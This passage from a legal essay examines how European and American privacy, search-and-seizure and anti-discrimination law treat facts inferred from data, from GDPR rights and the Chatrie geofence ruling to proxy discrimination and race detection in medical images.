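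Companies often object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that a company can explain its procedure and principles without disclosing the algorithm, and that a dispute over trade secrets can be heard in closed proceedings. The regulator or court then sees the disputed information and decides how much to release. A company can no longer rely on *YS* to withhold all of its reasoning, at least for automated decisions.

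Companies may refuse abusive access requests. The CJEU clarified the limits in March 2026 in *Brillen Rottler*, a German case covered by Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of European Union issued judgment*.

The right to correction is harder to apply to inferred data because it covers inaccurate data, and it is often unclear what would make a prediction inaccurate. In 2018 guidelines on profiling, EU regulators imagined a medical practice whose computer puts a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. He may never fall ill, but the statement about his risk could still be statistically correct. The regulators said he could add his own statement to the record.

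*Nowak* raised a similar problem, since a candidate cannot use data protection law to correct his wrong answers after an exam. He could only complain of an error in the record, for example if someone had swapped his script with another candidate's. This leaves people poorly protected against bad inferences, which are common enough to matter. *The Legal Status of Inferences* (Holder, 2020) points out that no organisation can be certain an inference is true, and that some inferences are plainly wrong.

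The right to erasure covers inferred data but applies only on certain grounds, such as when the company no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. Erasure may also achieve very little. If a shop deletes a customer's pregnancy score but keeps her receipts, it can recalculate the score. If it deletes the receipts too, its model can still calculate a new score from her next purchases.

*Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, a response to the article *Brokering Safety*, describes the same difficulty with American data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal data. The law relies on individuals to protect themselves through opt-outs and deletion requests, but the brokers' systems can reconstruct the data a person has had removed.

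The right to portability, which lets people take their data to another company, does not cover inferred data because it applies only to data a person has "provided". Regulators count data a device observes as provided, such as a heart rate recorded by a fitness watch, but exclude conclusions the company draws, such as an assessment of the wearer's health. A customer can therefore take her listening history to a rival music service but cannot insist on taking the first service's profile of her tastes.

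The right to object may be a customer's most useful right against a shop that sends her baby coupons. If she objects to profiling for direct marketing, the shop must stop, whatever its reasons. But she has to know or suspect that the profiling is happening, and the shop can easily hide it by mixing the baby coupons with offers for lawnmowers.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with code numbers, keeps the key and gives the records to a research firm. Under the proposal, the records would be personal data for the firm only if the firm itself had means it was reasonably likely to use to identify the patients.

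The Commission relied on *EDPS v SRB* (2025), in which the CJEU accepted that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another. But this test is difficult to apply as language models get better at identifying people. A firm that could not reasonably identify patients when it received their coded records might be able to a year later.

In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the proposal. The two bodies said the change went beyond the Court's case law and would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's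 *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

The European Parliament had not settled its own position by then, and negotiations cannot begin until it does. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting that position, also opposes changing the definition, according to *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026). The change now looks unlikely to become law.

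The proposals on sensitive data have a better chance. The Commission proposed an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. According to a note from the Council of the EU, it would apply only to companies that do not aim to process sensitive data but find that some remains. The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) that the member states support the exception with additional safeguards. A leaked draft would have limited most of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have undone *OT*, but the Commission dropped this idea before publishing its proposal.

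The exception would solve a problem with training on web text, which contains many remarks about people's health and religion. Under the rule on mixed data from *Meta Platforms*, a few of these remarks could make it unlawful to use a whole training set. The exception would not help a shop that builds a model to predict which customers are pregnant, because the shop is trying to infer the sensitive fact. It is less clear what would happen if a developer trained a general model with no such aim and a shop then used it to make the same prediction.

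### Inferences in American law

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. StateScoop reports that state laws often leave inferences out of deletion rights and definitions of sensitive data. California, Washington and Colorado each give more protection, in different ways.

California's privacy statute treats inferences as personal information if a business uses them to create a profile of a consumer's characteristics, such as her preferences, attitudes or abilities. In a March 2022 opinion, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded that consumers could ask to see inferences a business had generated itself, even if it had drawn them from public records, which the statute otherwise excludes. A business may keep its algorithm secret but must normally disclose the inference. The opinion does not cover inferences made for purposes other than creating a profile, such as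 working out a customer's full postal code to deliver a parcel.

The Attorney General's opinion does not bind the courts, though they give such opinions considerable weight. The right to delete is also narrower than the right to know, because it covers only information that the business collected from the consumer. A Californian may therefore be able to find out that a shop has inferred she is pregnant, but not to make it delete that inference. But regulations adopted in 2025 under the state's Delete Act require data brokers to delete inferences too.

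Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, explicitly covers health information that a company derives from non-health information, by algorithms or any other means. It also defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive". A company therefore needs consent to infer a health condition, as it would to ask about one, unless it needs the information to provide something the consumer has requested.

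The Washington Attorney General's guidance uses the Target story as its example. A shop that records purchases of toiletries does not hold health data just because someone could infer a shopper's health from them. If the shop uses those purchases to give shoppers a pregnancy score, the score is health data. Consumers can sue under the Act, but it does not protect people in their role as employees, so the food company's employee could not use it against her employer.

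Colorado's rules create a category of "sensitive data inferences". *Privacy by proxy*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of a company that infers someone's religion from phone location data showing a visit to a mosque. Without the person's consent, the company must delete the inference within hours and meet other conditions, such as not selling it.

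The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and has used this power against companies that sell sensitive inferences. In January 2024 it accused InMarket, a marketing company, of using people's movements and other data to sort them into about 2,000 advertising groups, including "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". In December 2024 it accused Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling information about people's health decisions, politics and religion that the company had inferred from phone locations.

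Both companies settled, so no court decided whether selling such inferences is unfair in itself. The FTC also objected that the companies had obtained or used the location data without proper consent. The cases therefore do not establish what would happen to a company that drew the same conclusions from properly obtained data.

### Solove's dilemma

All these laws need a rule on whether data count as sensitive merely because someone could infer sensitive facts from them. In October 2026 Solove argued that either rule causes problems. Counting such data as sensitive would cover nearly all personal data, because AI can combine ordinary details to reveal a person's health, religion or politics. But if the law excludes them, the protection is ineffective, because a company can infer the sensitive facts it is forbidden to ask for.

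The CJEU's broad test brings European law close to the first problem. If a supermarket receipt were health data because someone could infer an illness from it, the supermarket could not rely on its contract with the customer or its legitimate interests to keep the receipt. Neither is an exception to Article 9, so in practice the supermarket would need the customer's explicit consent to record an ordinary sale. Regulators do not enforce the law this way, but if almost every company is technically in breach, the law gives companies little guidance and regulators wide discretion.

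In the anti-doping case, the Court said that publishing sensitive data can still be lawful, for example when a proportionate law requires it for reasons of substantial public interest. That may help an anti-doping body that acts under a statute, but it doesn't help a supermarket.

Another reply is to set a probability threshold. If 5% of a shop's customers are pregnant and unscented lotion is 1.5 times as common in pregnant customers' baskets as in others', buying it raises the chance of pregnancy from 5% to only about 7%. A combination of products might raise it to 80%. The law could protect data about the combination but not about the lotion alone. The anti-doping ruling points toward a threshold, but *Lindenapotheke* required only "a certain degree" of probability, and no court has said how much is enough. As models improved, more data could also cross the threshold, so a data set that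 was safe to publish one year might be sensitive the next.

In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), which he summarises on his website TeachPrivacy, Solove calls categories of sensitive data arbitrary and a "dead end", and argues that the law should instead regulate data according to harm and risk. Similar proposals include a right to reasonable inferences, and the EU's AI Act already bans a few kinds of inference outright. Tech Policy Press' *AI, privacy and the hidden architecture of harm from inference* suggests regulating what a model can infer, because people cannot find and delete a capability as they could a record. These approaches avoid having to classify every receipt as sensitive or not. But risk and harm are harder to assess than whether a form asks about somebody's health, and fixed categories give companies some warning of what the law forbids.

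Washington treats inference as a form of collection, which is probably the best answer to the dilemma. The receipts remain ordinary data until a company uses them to look for pregnancies, and then it needs the same consent as if it had asked the customer directly. The law therefore doesn't have to treat nearly all data as sensitive just because nearly all data can reveal something sensitive.

This approach still has weaknesses. A company can make an inference in private, so the customer has nothing to notice or complain about. A company might also use a model to send baby coupons to people who buy certain products, without ever recording that anyone is pregnant, and could then argue that it had inferred nothing about their health.

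The approach also depends on consent, which most people give without reading the terms. IAPP's *A regulatory roadmap to AI and privacy* argues that AI is too complex for individuals to judge how it affects their privacy, and that the law should put more of the duty on organisations. A customer who accepts a notice about "health-related insights" may understand no more about what the company will infer than Target's customers did.

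Consent is also impractical when a company infers something about a person it has never dealt with, for example from a friend's profile or the background of a video. *Privacy by proxy* raises the problem of how a company could notify someone who has never given it any information. If the law still required that person's consent, the company would usually have to do without the inference. For people who aren't the company's customers, a rule about collecting information would then work as a rule against drawing the conclusion.

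## When police infer a private fact, have they carried out a search?

The Fourth Amendment is the main constitutional limit on American police when they infer a private fact, and it applies only if they have carried out a "search" or a seizure. Drawing a conclusion is not itself a search, but acquiring the data behind it may be. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court extended the amendment's protection to even a few hours of phone location records.

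### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Officers generally need a warrant before searching for evidence of a crime. A magistrate may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence. The warrant must also describe the search precisely. If the officers' conduct is not a search or seizure, the amendment does not require a warrant or even a reason. The amendment is a source rule because it limits how the government obtains information, not what officers conclude from it.

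Courts once decided whether police had carried out a search by asking whether officers had trespassed. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Court held that attaching a listening device to the outside of a phone booth was a search, although nobody had entered the booth. Since then, courts have also found a search when officers intrude on an expectation of privacy that society regards as reasonable.

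People usually have no such expectation about things they expose to public view. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a survey of case law in the Texas Law Review, cites as an example a 1986 decision that the government did not carry out a search when it photographed a Dow chemical plant from the air. A federal appeals court held that private photographers who did much the same to DuPont's plant had used improper means, so a competitor may be barred from taking a picture that an official is allowed to take.

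The third-party doctrine removes protection from much of the information people give to companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had given them to the bank voluntarily and taken the risk that it would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

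### Heat from a house in Oregon

In 1991 a federal agent, William Elliott, began to suspect that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon. Indoor growers often use powerful lamps, which give off heat. At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, Elliott and a colleague scanned the building from a car with a thermal imager, which shows how warm surfaces are. The roof over Kyllo's garage and one side wall were hotter than the rest of his home and much warmer than his neighbours' homes. Elliott concluded that Kyllo was using lamps to grow marijuana. A magistrate issued a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and utility bills, and agents found more than 100 plants.

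In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the scan was a search. Justice Stevens, writing for the dissenters, argued that the imager had measured only the outside of the house, and that a passer-by might learn as much by noticing where snow melted first. He reasoned that the agents had only deduced what was happening inside, and he thought it "quite absurd" to call their thought processes searches.

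Justice Scalia replied for the majority that this argument would permit even radar that detects people through walls, since somebody has to interpret the signal. He also cited *United States v. Karo* (1984), in which police had inferred from a beeper's signal that a can of ether was inside a house. The Court had held that monitoring the beeper was an unlawful search, and Scalia rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search".

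He treated the measurement of heat as the search. In a footnote, he wrote that if the dissent meant only that an inference is not a search, "we certainly agree". All nine justices therefore agreed that officers do not carry out a search merely by drawing a conclusion.

Like the scan, high electricity use on the utility bills can suggest that someone is running powerful lamps, but no justice said that reading the bills was a search. The Court sent the case back for a judge to decide whether the evidence other than the scan was enough to justify the warrant.

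Scalia also rejected the argument that police may use a forbidden method if they could have learned the same fact lawfully. They could find out how many people are in a house by watching it all year, but that does not entitle them to break in. Similarly, under trade secret law, someone who gets a secret through bribery has no defence on the ground that he could have worked it out himself.

The *Kyllo* majority limited its rule to technology that reveals details of the home that officers could otherwise have learned only by entering, "at least" where the technology is not in general public use. Stevens objected that manufacturers had already made thousands of thermal imagers and that anyone could rent one. He called the condition perverse because the threat to privacy would grow as such equipment spread. With that condition, the rule would offer little protection against an AI model that the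 public already uses. A model also measures nothing in the house, so a court might not apply *Kyllo* to it at all.

### One journey and a way of life

A second line of cases concerns tracking. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a beeper to follow a car, and the Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements. *United States v. Jones* (2012) involved a more powerful device, a GPS tracker that police attached to Antoine Jones's car and used to record its movements for four weeks.

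In *United States v. Jones*, all nine justices found that police had carried out a search, but they disagreed about what the search consisted of (Thompson 2012, Congressional Research Service). The majority relied on the fact that police had physically attached a GPS device to a car. Five justices, in two concurring opinions, said that the monitoring itself violated a reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, argued that nobody expected police to record a car's every movement for so long.

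Their approach became known as the mosaic theory of the Fourth Amendment. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, contrasts it with the traditional method of judging each step of an investigation separately. Under the theory, a series of steps can be a search even if no single step would be. It restricts the police, whereas the securities law theory of the same name protects analysts.

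The appeals court in the same case had written that "no single journey reveals the habits and patterns" that make up a way of life (quoted by Welty in *The Supreme Court on GPS Tracking*). Judge Sentelle disagreed, saying that a driver's expectation of privacy on the highway was zero and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero" (quoted by Lawfare).

Seeing a car repeatedly can reveal much more about its driver than seeing it once. Suppose 1,000 people park at a medical building on a Monday, and 20 of them are dialysis patients who come three times a week. If police see a car there that Monday, its driver has a 2% chance of being a dialysis patient. If only five of the other 980 drivers also come three times that week, the driver of a car that police see there three times has an 80% chance of being one.

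Sentelle could accept this arithmetic because he was adding up legal expectations rather than information. His argument works if people who go out in public accept whatever an observer might deduce, but it is much weaker if their expectations depend on what observers can realistically find out. Alito took the second view. He noted that before computers, following someone for a long time was difficult and costly, so police rarely did it.

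### How *Carpenter* used the line about inference

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police were investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores. Without a warrant, they obtained phone company records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records contained 12,898 location points. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days or more of such records was a search.

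The records placed Carpenter only within areas of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, so investigators needed other information to infer that he had been at the robberies. The Court still held that the government had carried out a search. Chief Justice Roberts repeated the line from *Kyllo* about inference and wrote that the government could use the records, with other information, to "deduce a detailed log of Carpenter's movements".

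In *Kyllo*, the Court rejected the excuse that police had only inferred a private fact. In *Carpenter*, it treated what police could deduce from the records as a reason to protect those records. In a commentary also titled *Carpenter v. United States*, Kaminski (2018) sees the beginning of an understanding that the law should protect sensitive inferences themselves. That goes further than the Court's holding. Carpenter won because police had obtained the records, and the Court did not say whether he would have won if they had only analysed records they already held lawfully.

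Kaminski also asks how far this reasoning extends. If location records are sensitive because of what can be inferred from them, then phone records, bank records or almost anything else could be sensitive too. European courts face the same problem with health data.

### How many pieces make a search?

*Carpenter* left open whether police could obtain less than seven days of records without carrying out a search. Lower courts gave conflicting answers, according to *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*. In *People v. Edwards*, a court held that obtaining two days of records was not a search and compared short-term data to a snapshot of someone on the street. In *People v. Simpson*, another court saw little difference between three days and seven, and held that obtaining three days of records was a search.

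Courts that apply the mosaic theory must also decide whether to combine data from different kinds of surveillance or from separate periods. An officer who queries a database may not learn whether she needed a warrant until a judge considers how much data she received.

Dorf on Law's *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020) replies that nearly every area of law involves drawing lines and that few other problems had appeared in practice. As a compromise, it proposes rejecting the strongest form of the mosaic theory but still considering the amount of data. Judges can probably use this approach, but it is less helpful to an officer who must decide beforehand whether to seek a warrant.

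Some researchers hoped that computer science could identify when police have gathered so much data about a person that they have carried out a search. *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes a paper by legal scholars and computer scientists, including Renée Hutchins and Tony Jebara, that used machine learning to study when data form such a "mosaic". A test based on what a model can infer would at least rely on measurement instead of guesswork. But like a probability threshold for sensitive data, it would cover more data as models improved.

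Other scholars proposed tests that apply regardless of how much surveillance police used in a particular case. David Gray and Danielle Citron would ask whether the technology is capable of broad, indiscriminate surveillance. Kerr later proposed the Source Rule, under which police would carry out a search whenever they learned "any fact" that came from a type of record *Carpenter* protects.

### Two hours near a credit union

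On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Video and witnesses suggested that he had been talking on a phone, but police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to provide data about phones that were near a given place at a given time. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The warrant had three steps:

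1. Google gave police anonymised data for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.
2. Police chose nine of them, and Google provided two hours of their movements, including places outside the circle.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie.

The data from the second step included no names, but it showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. A track that leads to someone's house is a strong clue to who carried the phone, so removing the names gave these people limited protection.

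The lower courts disagreed about whether police had carried out a search, and the full appeals court split seven to seven. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the police had. Justice Kagan wrote the opinion, which Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson joined. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented.

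The government argued that two hours of data reveal little about a person's life. A single stop at a doctor's office, for example, "does not in itself identify the reason for the visit". This argument was about what police could infer, though none of the opinions discusses inference as a separate question. Kagan replied that one visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can be private enough. In the dialysis example, police needed three sightings because the building had many other visitors. If it had housed only a dialysis clinic, a single sighting would have been much stronger evidence.

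Kagan's broader answer was that the Fourth Amendment applies however small the intrusion. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house. The surveillance in *Katz* was a search even though the investigators recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. Police who can choose any two hours from a record of all a person's movements are using a very powerful tool, even if they look at little of the data.

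She added that a time limit would be hard to apply. If police could freely obtain six hours of data, they might ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. The Court's decision therefore makes it a search to obtain even a small amount of historical phone location data, so courts no longer have to decide how many pieces are enough. This result is close to Kerr's Source Rule.

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. Carpenter's phone had created tower records automatically, but Chatrie had turned on Location History, as had only about a third of Google's account holders. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompted people to enable it and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not say in the prompt how often it would record their location or that police might obtain the data.

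She also noted that almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires them to choose to use a service. They do not give up constitutional protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

Gorsuch would abandon the test based on expectations of privacy. He asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for two hours was a search if an officer could have followed him for that long without conducting a search. He relied on property instead. Google's terms called the location data the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch therefore considered the data to be among Chatrie's "effects", even though Google stored them, just as a car still belongs to a driver who gives the keys to a valet.

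### What the Court left open in *Chatrie*

The police had a warrant, so the decision does not mean that they acted unlawfully. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant met the constitutional requirements at each step. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held that it did not meet them in at least the second and third steps. The warrant gave no criteria for choosing among the users, and officers first asked for further data on all 19. They shortened the list only because Google insisted.

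Chatrie may still lose, because courts can admit evidence that officers obtained by reasonably relying on a defective warrant. Alito put Chatrie's chance of excluding the evidence at "virtually zero" and argued that the Court should not have heard the case. Thomas joined only that part of Alito's dissent. Alito also pointed out that the procedure was obsolete. In July 2025, Google began storing Location History on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

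On the merits, Alito argued that two hours of data centred on a public place were far less revealing than the records in *Carpenter*, and that Chatrie had shared the data voluntarily. Barrett joined this argument. She had no objection to *Carpenter* but thought the decision did not protect data about public movements that a person had chosen to give to Google.

Writing only for himself, Alito also asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He said these records still fall squarely within the third-party doctrine, although they can reveal as much as location data. If he is right, police could obtain a woman's shopping history without a warrant and use Target's method to infer that she was pregnant. The majority's reasoning about ordinary phone use gives her an argument that they needed a warrant, at least if she shopped through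 an app, but its holding concerns only location.

### Analysing data that police already hold

In *Kyllo*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the Court restricted how police acquired data. It has not ruled that analysing lawfully held data is a search, even when it has considered what the data could reveal.

Suppose a police department has lawfully collected years of licence-plate sightings, arrest reports and public social media posts. An officer asks an AI model which residents probably attend a particular mosque. The model combines thousands of details from these records and returns a list of names. Under the Court's existing holdings, asking the model was probably not a search.

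A resident could use the mosaic theory to argue that collecting so many sightings was a search, even if recording each one was not. *Carpenter* gives that argument some support, but the Court said its decision did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras.

She could also point out that the search in *Chatrie* consisted of selecting a few hours of data from an existing database. The government would reply that police had to get Chatrie's data from Google, while a department's plate sightings are its own observations of public roads.

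Treating the analysis as a search would create a different problem. Kagan wrote in *Chatrie* that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds", because an officer cannot know the result in advance. A rule covering only analyses with sensitive results would conflict with this principle, while one covering every analysis would require a warrant before a detective could compare two witness statements. A more workable rule might cover software queries across large databases, whatever they returned. Stevens's objection to calling thoughts searches would apply less strongly to this rule, because a query is an officer's action, which a court can examine.

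None of the opinions in *Chatrie* addresses data that police buy. Data brokers such as Gravy Analytics have sold information inferred from phone locations, and police could in principle buy from them. The government could argue that it demanded nothing and bought only what other customers could buy. A defendant could reply that the Court described the search as acquiring the data, and that using an app does not mean agreeing to let the government have the data. Under Gorsuch's approach, the answer might depend on whether the user had given the app's owner a right to sell the data.

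A broker might also sell only its conclusions, such as a list of people who probably visit a certain clinic, without the location records behind them. Kerr's Source Rule would appear to cover the list, because police would learn facts that came from protected records. *Chatrie* offers some support for this. Alito objected that Google had given police a spreadsheet of facts drawn from its files, not the files themselves, but the majority still found a search. However, police had compelled Google to produce the spreadsheet, while a broker would be selling its list by choice.

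## Can a decision discriminate if the decision-maker never saw the protected trait?

A decision can discriminate even if nobody who made it knew the person's race, sex or health. American and European law both recognise this, although US agencies have been withdrawing many of the rules that recognise it during 2025 and 2026. AI makes the problem harder, because a model that never receives a protected trait can often use other facts that reveal it.

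### Treatment and impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. One, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when an employer rejects an applicant because she is a woman. The ban on it is a use rule. The obvious way to comply is to delete the trait from application forms and a model's inputs, since an employer who never knew an applicant's sex seems unable to have acted on it.

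The law has long recognised that a decision-maker can discriminate through a proxy, a permitted fact that correlates with a protected trait and can stand in for it. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) gives the example of redlining. When mid-twentieth-century laws stopped American banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many of them refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods instead. Firms that did this in order to avoid Black customers were still guilty of disparate treatment.

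Whether using a proxy counts as discrimination depends on why the decision-maker used it. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a man whose pension was about to vest. The Supreme Court held that this was not in itself age discrimination, because years of service and age are different even though they correlate. It would have been if the company had targeted people with pensions on the assumption that they were older.

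Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without adequate justification, regardless of intent. The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test, neither of which had much to do with job performance. Both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company.

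In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. A claim that reaches trial has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

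### When a postcode stands in for a group

Suppose a company uses software to decide which job applicants to interview. The software is given each applicant's postcode but not whether they belong to group A or group B. In group A, 80% of applicants live in postcode 1, and in group B only 20% do. The software approves 70% of applicants from postcode 1 and 30% from postcode 2.

| | Group A | Group B |
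|---|---|---|
| Applicants in postcode 1 | 800 | 200 |
| Approved (70%) | 560 | 140 |
| Applicants in postcode 2 | 200 | 800 |
| Approved (30%) | 60 | 240 |
| Total approved out of 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 380 (38%) |

Group B's approval rate is about 61% of group A's. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of disparate impact. The company could truthfully say that it never recorded anyone's group and that it treated everyone in the same postcode alike.

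The company can still win if it fails the four-fifths test. For example, it might show that people from postcode 2 tend to resign because the journey to work takes two hours. An applicant could then reply that the company should ask about journey times instead, which would also help people in postcode 2 who own a car.

Deleting the postcode may change little, because the software might still have each applicant's school, previous employers and phone number. Weak clues to a person's group add up, just as clues to a pregnancy do. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* that removing the protected trait, called "fairness through unawareness", fails for this reason. They measure the problem by training a second model to guess the trait from the remaining inputs. If it guesses well, those inputs still reveal the trait.

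They also studied when proxies do the most damage, using five data sets of ordinary records and two of medical images. They corrupted the training data, then tested the resulting models on clean data. In some runs they removed members of a disadvantaged group. In others they changed that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, or made the proxies stronger or weaker. Removing people mattered less than researchers usually assume. Strong proxies combined with wrong outcomes could do far more damage.

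That result makes sense. If managers used to underrate good workers from group B, a model trained on their ratings will learn to predict poor performance for group B. It can apply this error to new applicants only if something in their files indicates who belongs to group B.

### Race in an X-ray

A developer can spot a postcode in a list of inputs, but an image comes with no such list. In 2022 Gichoya and colleagues reported, in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, that models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. Given two X-rays from patients of different races, the models would correctly tell which was which between 91% and 99% of the time, depending on the data set.

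The researchers could not find what allowed the models to predict race. Body mass index, breast density and patients' diseases were poor predictors of it. The models could even predict race from images so heavily filtered that a person could not tell they were X-rays.

Lotter (2024) later found a partial explanation in two large American data sets, where technical factors such as the angle of the X-ray and the way software had processed the image influenced the models' predictions of race. When he corrected for some of these factors, a diagnostic model's rate of missed disease differed less between groups. The models may therefore have been detecting differences in patients' care as well as in their bodies.

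A model that can detect race does not necessarily use it to make a diagnosis, as Glocker and colleagues cautioned in 2023. But Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that models that encoded patients' demographic traits more strongly tended to have larger gaps in accuracy between groups. Corrections that closed the gaps on one hospital's data often failed on another's. A hospital therefore has to compare a model's errors between racial groups among its own patients, which requires knowing their race.

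### Why a model finds proxies

Prince and Schwarcz argue that AI makes discrimination by proxy "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids using a trait that helps predict what a firm wants to know and no permitted data measures the same thing more directly. Their definition of proxy discrimination is narrower than disparate impact because it requires that a neutral fact be useful to the firm at least partly because it correlates with the forbidden trait.

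*Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) illustrates this with drivers who shop at a men's clothing store. Suppose that men cost a car insurer an average of $1,000 a year in claims and women cost $800, and that half of its customers are men. The insurer may not use sex to set prices, but its model has data on which customers shop at the store. If 40% of customers shop there, and 90% of those shoppers are men, the model will predict claims of $980 for the shoppers and about $847 for everyone else. A woman who buys her husband's shirts there will pay about $133 more than one who doesn't.

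A car insurer's model might use shirt purchases at a particular store to predict claims, even though buying shirts has no effect on driving. If the purchases predict claims only because they correlate with sex, they would add nothing to the prediction once the model included sex. Prince and Schwarcz would use this test to identify the purchases as a proxy for sex. Nobody at the insurer needs to have intended or noticed this, because training picks out whatever combination of inputs best predicts claims.

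When one fact reveals two traits, the same test can show which one the fact is a proxy for. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns to improve African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership would be a proxy for genetic risk, because members are more likely to come from affected families. It would probably not be a proxy for race, even though Black customers would pay more, because it would still predict claims among customers of the same race.

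Prince and Schwarcz accept that better data can sometimes solve the problem. Sex predicts car accidents partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. An insurer with sensors that record sudden braking can measure care directly, so signs of a driver's sex add less to its predictions. But people with the harmful form of the Huntington's disease gene almost always develop the illness, and nothing else predicts it as well.

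"Inevitable" is still too strong for rare traits. Suppose that 10 of an insurer's 100,000 customers carry a harmful gene. Five of these carriers visit a support group's website, as does one in every 1,000 other customers. Only five of the roughly 105 visitors would have the gene, and the insurer's records might contain too few claims from those five for a model to learn the pattern. The argument is much stronger for common traits such as sex, and for firms with enormous data sets.

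It can also be hard to say why a fact is useful. If people in postcode 2 have long journeys and mostly belong to group B, a model may give the postcode weight for either reason or both. The company would need data on group membership and journey times to separate the two, and even then the answer might depend on which other facts it included.

Insurers object, more basically, that charging people according to their risk is fair and keeps premiums down for everybody else. Prince and Schwarcz reply that lawmakers rejected this argument when they banned the use of a trait that predicts risk. A ban on pricing health insurance by genetic risk is meant to stop people with unlucky genes from paying more, and it fails if insurers charge them more on some other basis. This reply is convincing for laws that aim to share risk, but weaker for laws aimed mainly at prejudice, where the reason for a decision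 matters as much as its result.

### Does the genetic discrimination law cover inferred risk?

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) contains the clearest source rule in American discrimination law, a ban on acquiring genetic information. The Act applies to employers and health insurers, but not to life, disability or long-term care insurers. State laws on those insurers vary, so the life insurer in the BRCA example might be allowed to use even a genetic test.

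An employer that inferred the same risk might also avoid liability under GINA. The statute defines genetic information as information about a person's genetic tests, family members' genetic tests, or diseases that have appeared in the family. A genetic test must analyse DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites. A model that estimates a job applicant's cancer risk from shopping records analyses none of these, so on a literal reading its estimate is not genetic information.

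The answer may be different if the model infers something about a relative. A person whose parent has Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it. If a model concludes from an applicant's posts that his mother has the disease, that conclusion is information about a disease in the family, which the definition covers even if it doesn't come from a medical file. Congress covered family history, the most obvious proxy for genetic risk, but a model can use other proxies, such as spending habits, television viewing or location data.

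The EEOC's regulations treat an internet search likely to turn up genetic information as a request for it, which GINA forbids. The statute exempts information from commercially and publicly available sources such as newspapers, but the regulations deny that exemption to employers who go looking for genetic information. An employer who told a model to search for illnesses in applicants' families would therefore take a serious legal risk, while one whose model used shopping data only to predict absences would have a better defence.

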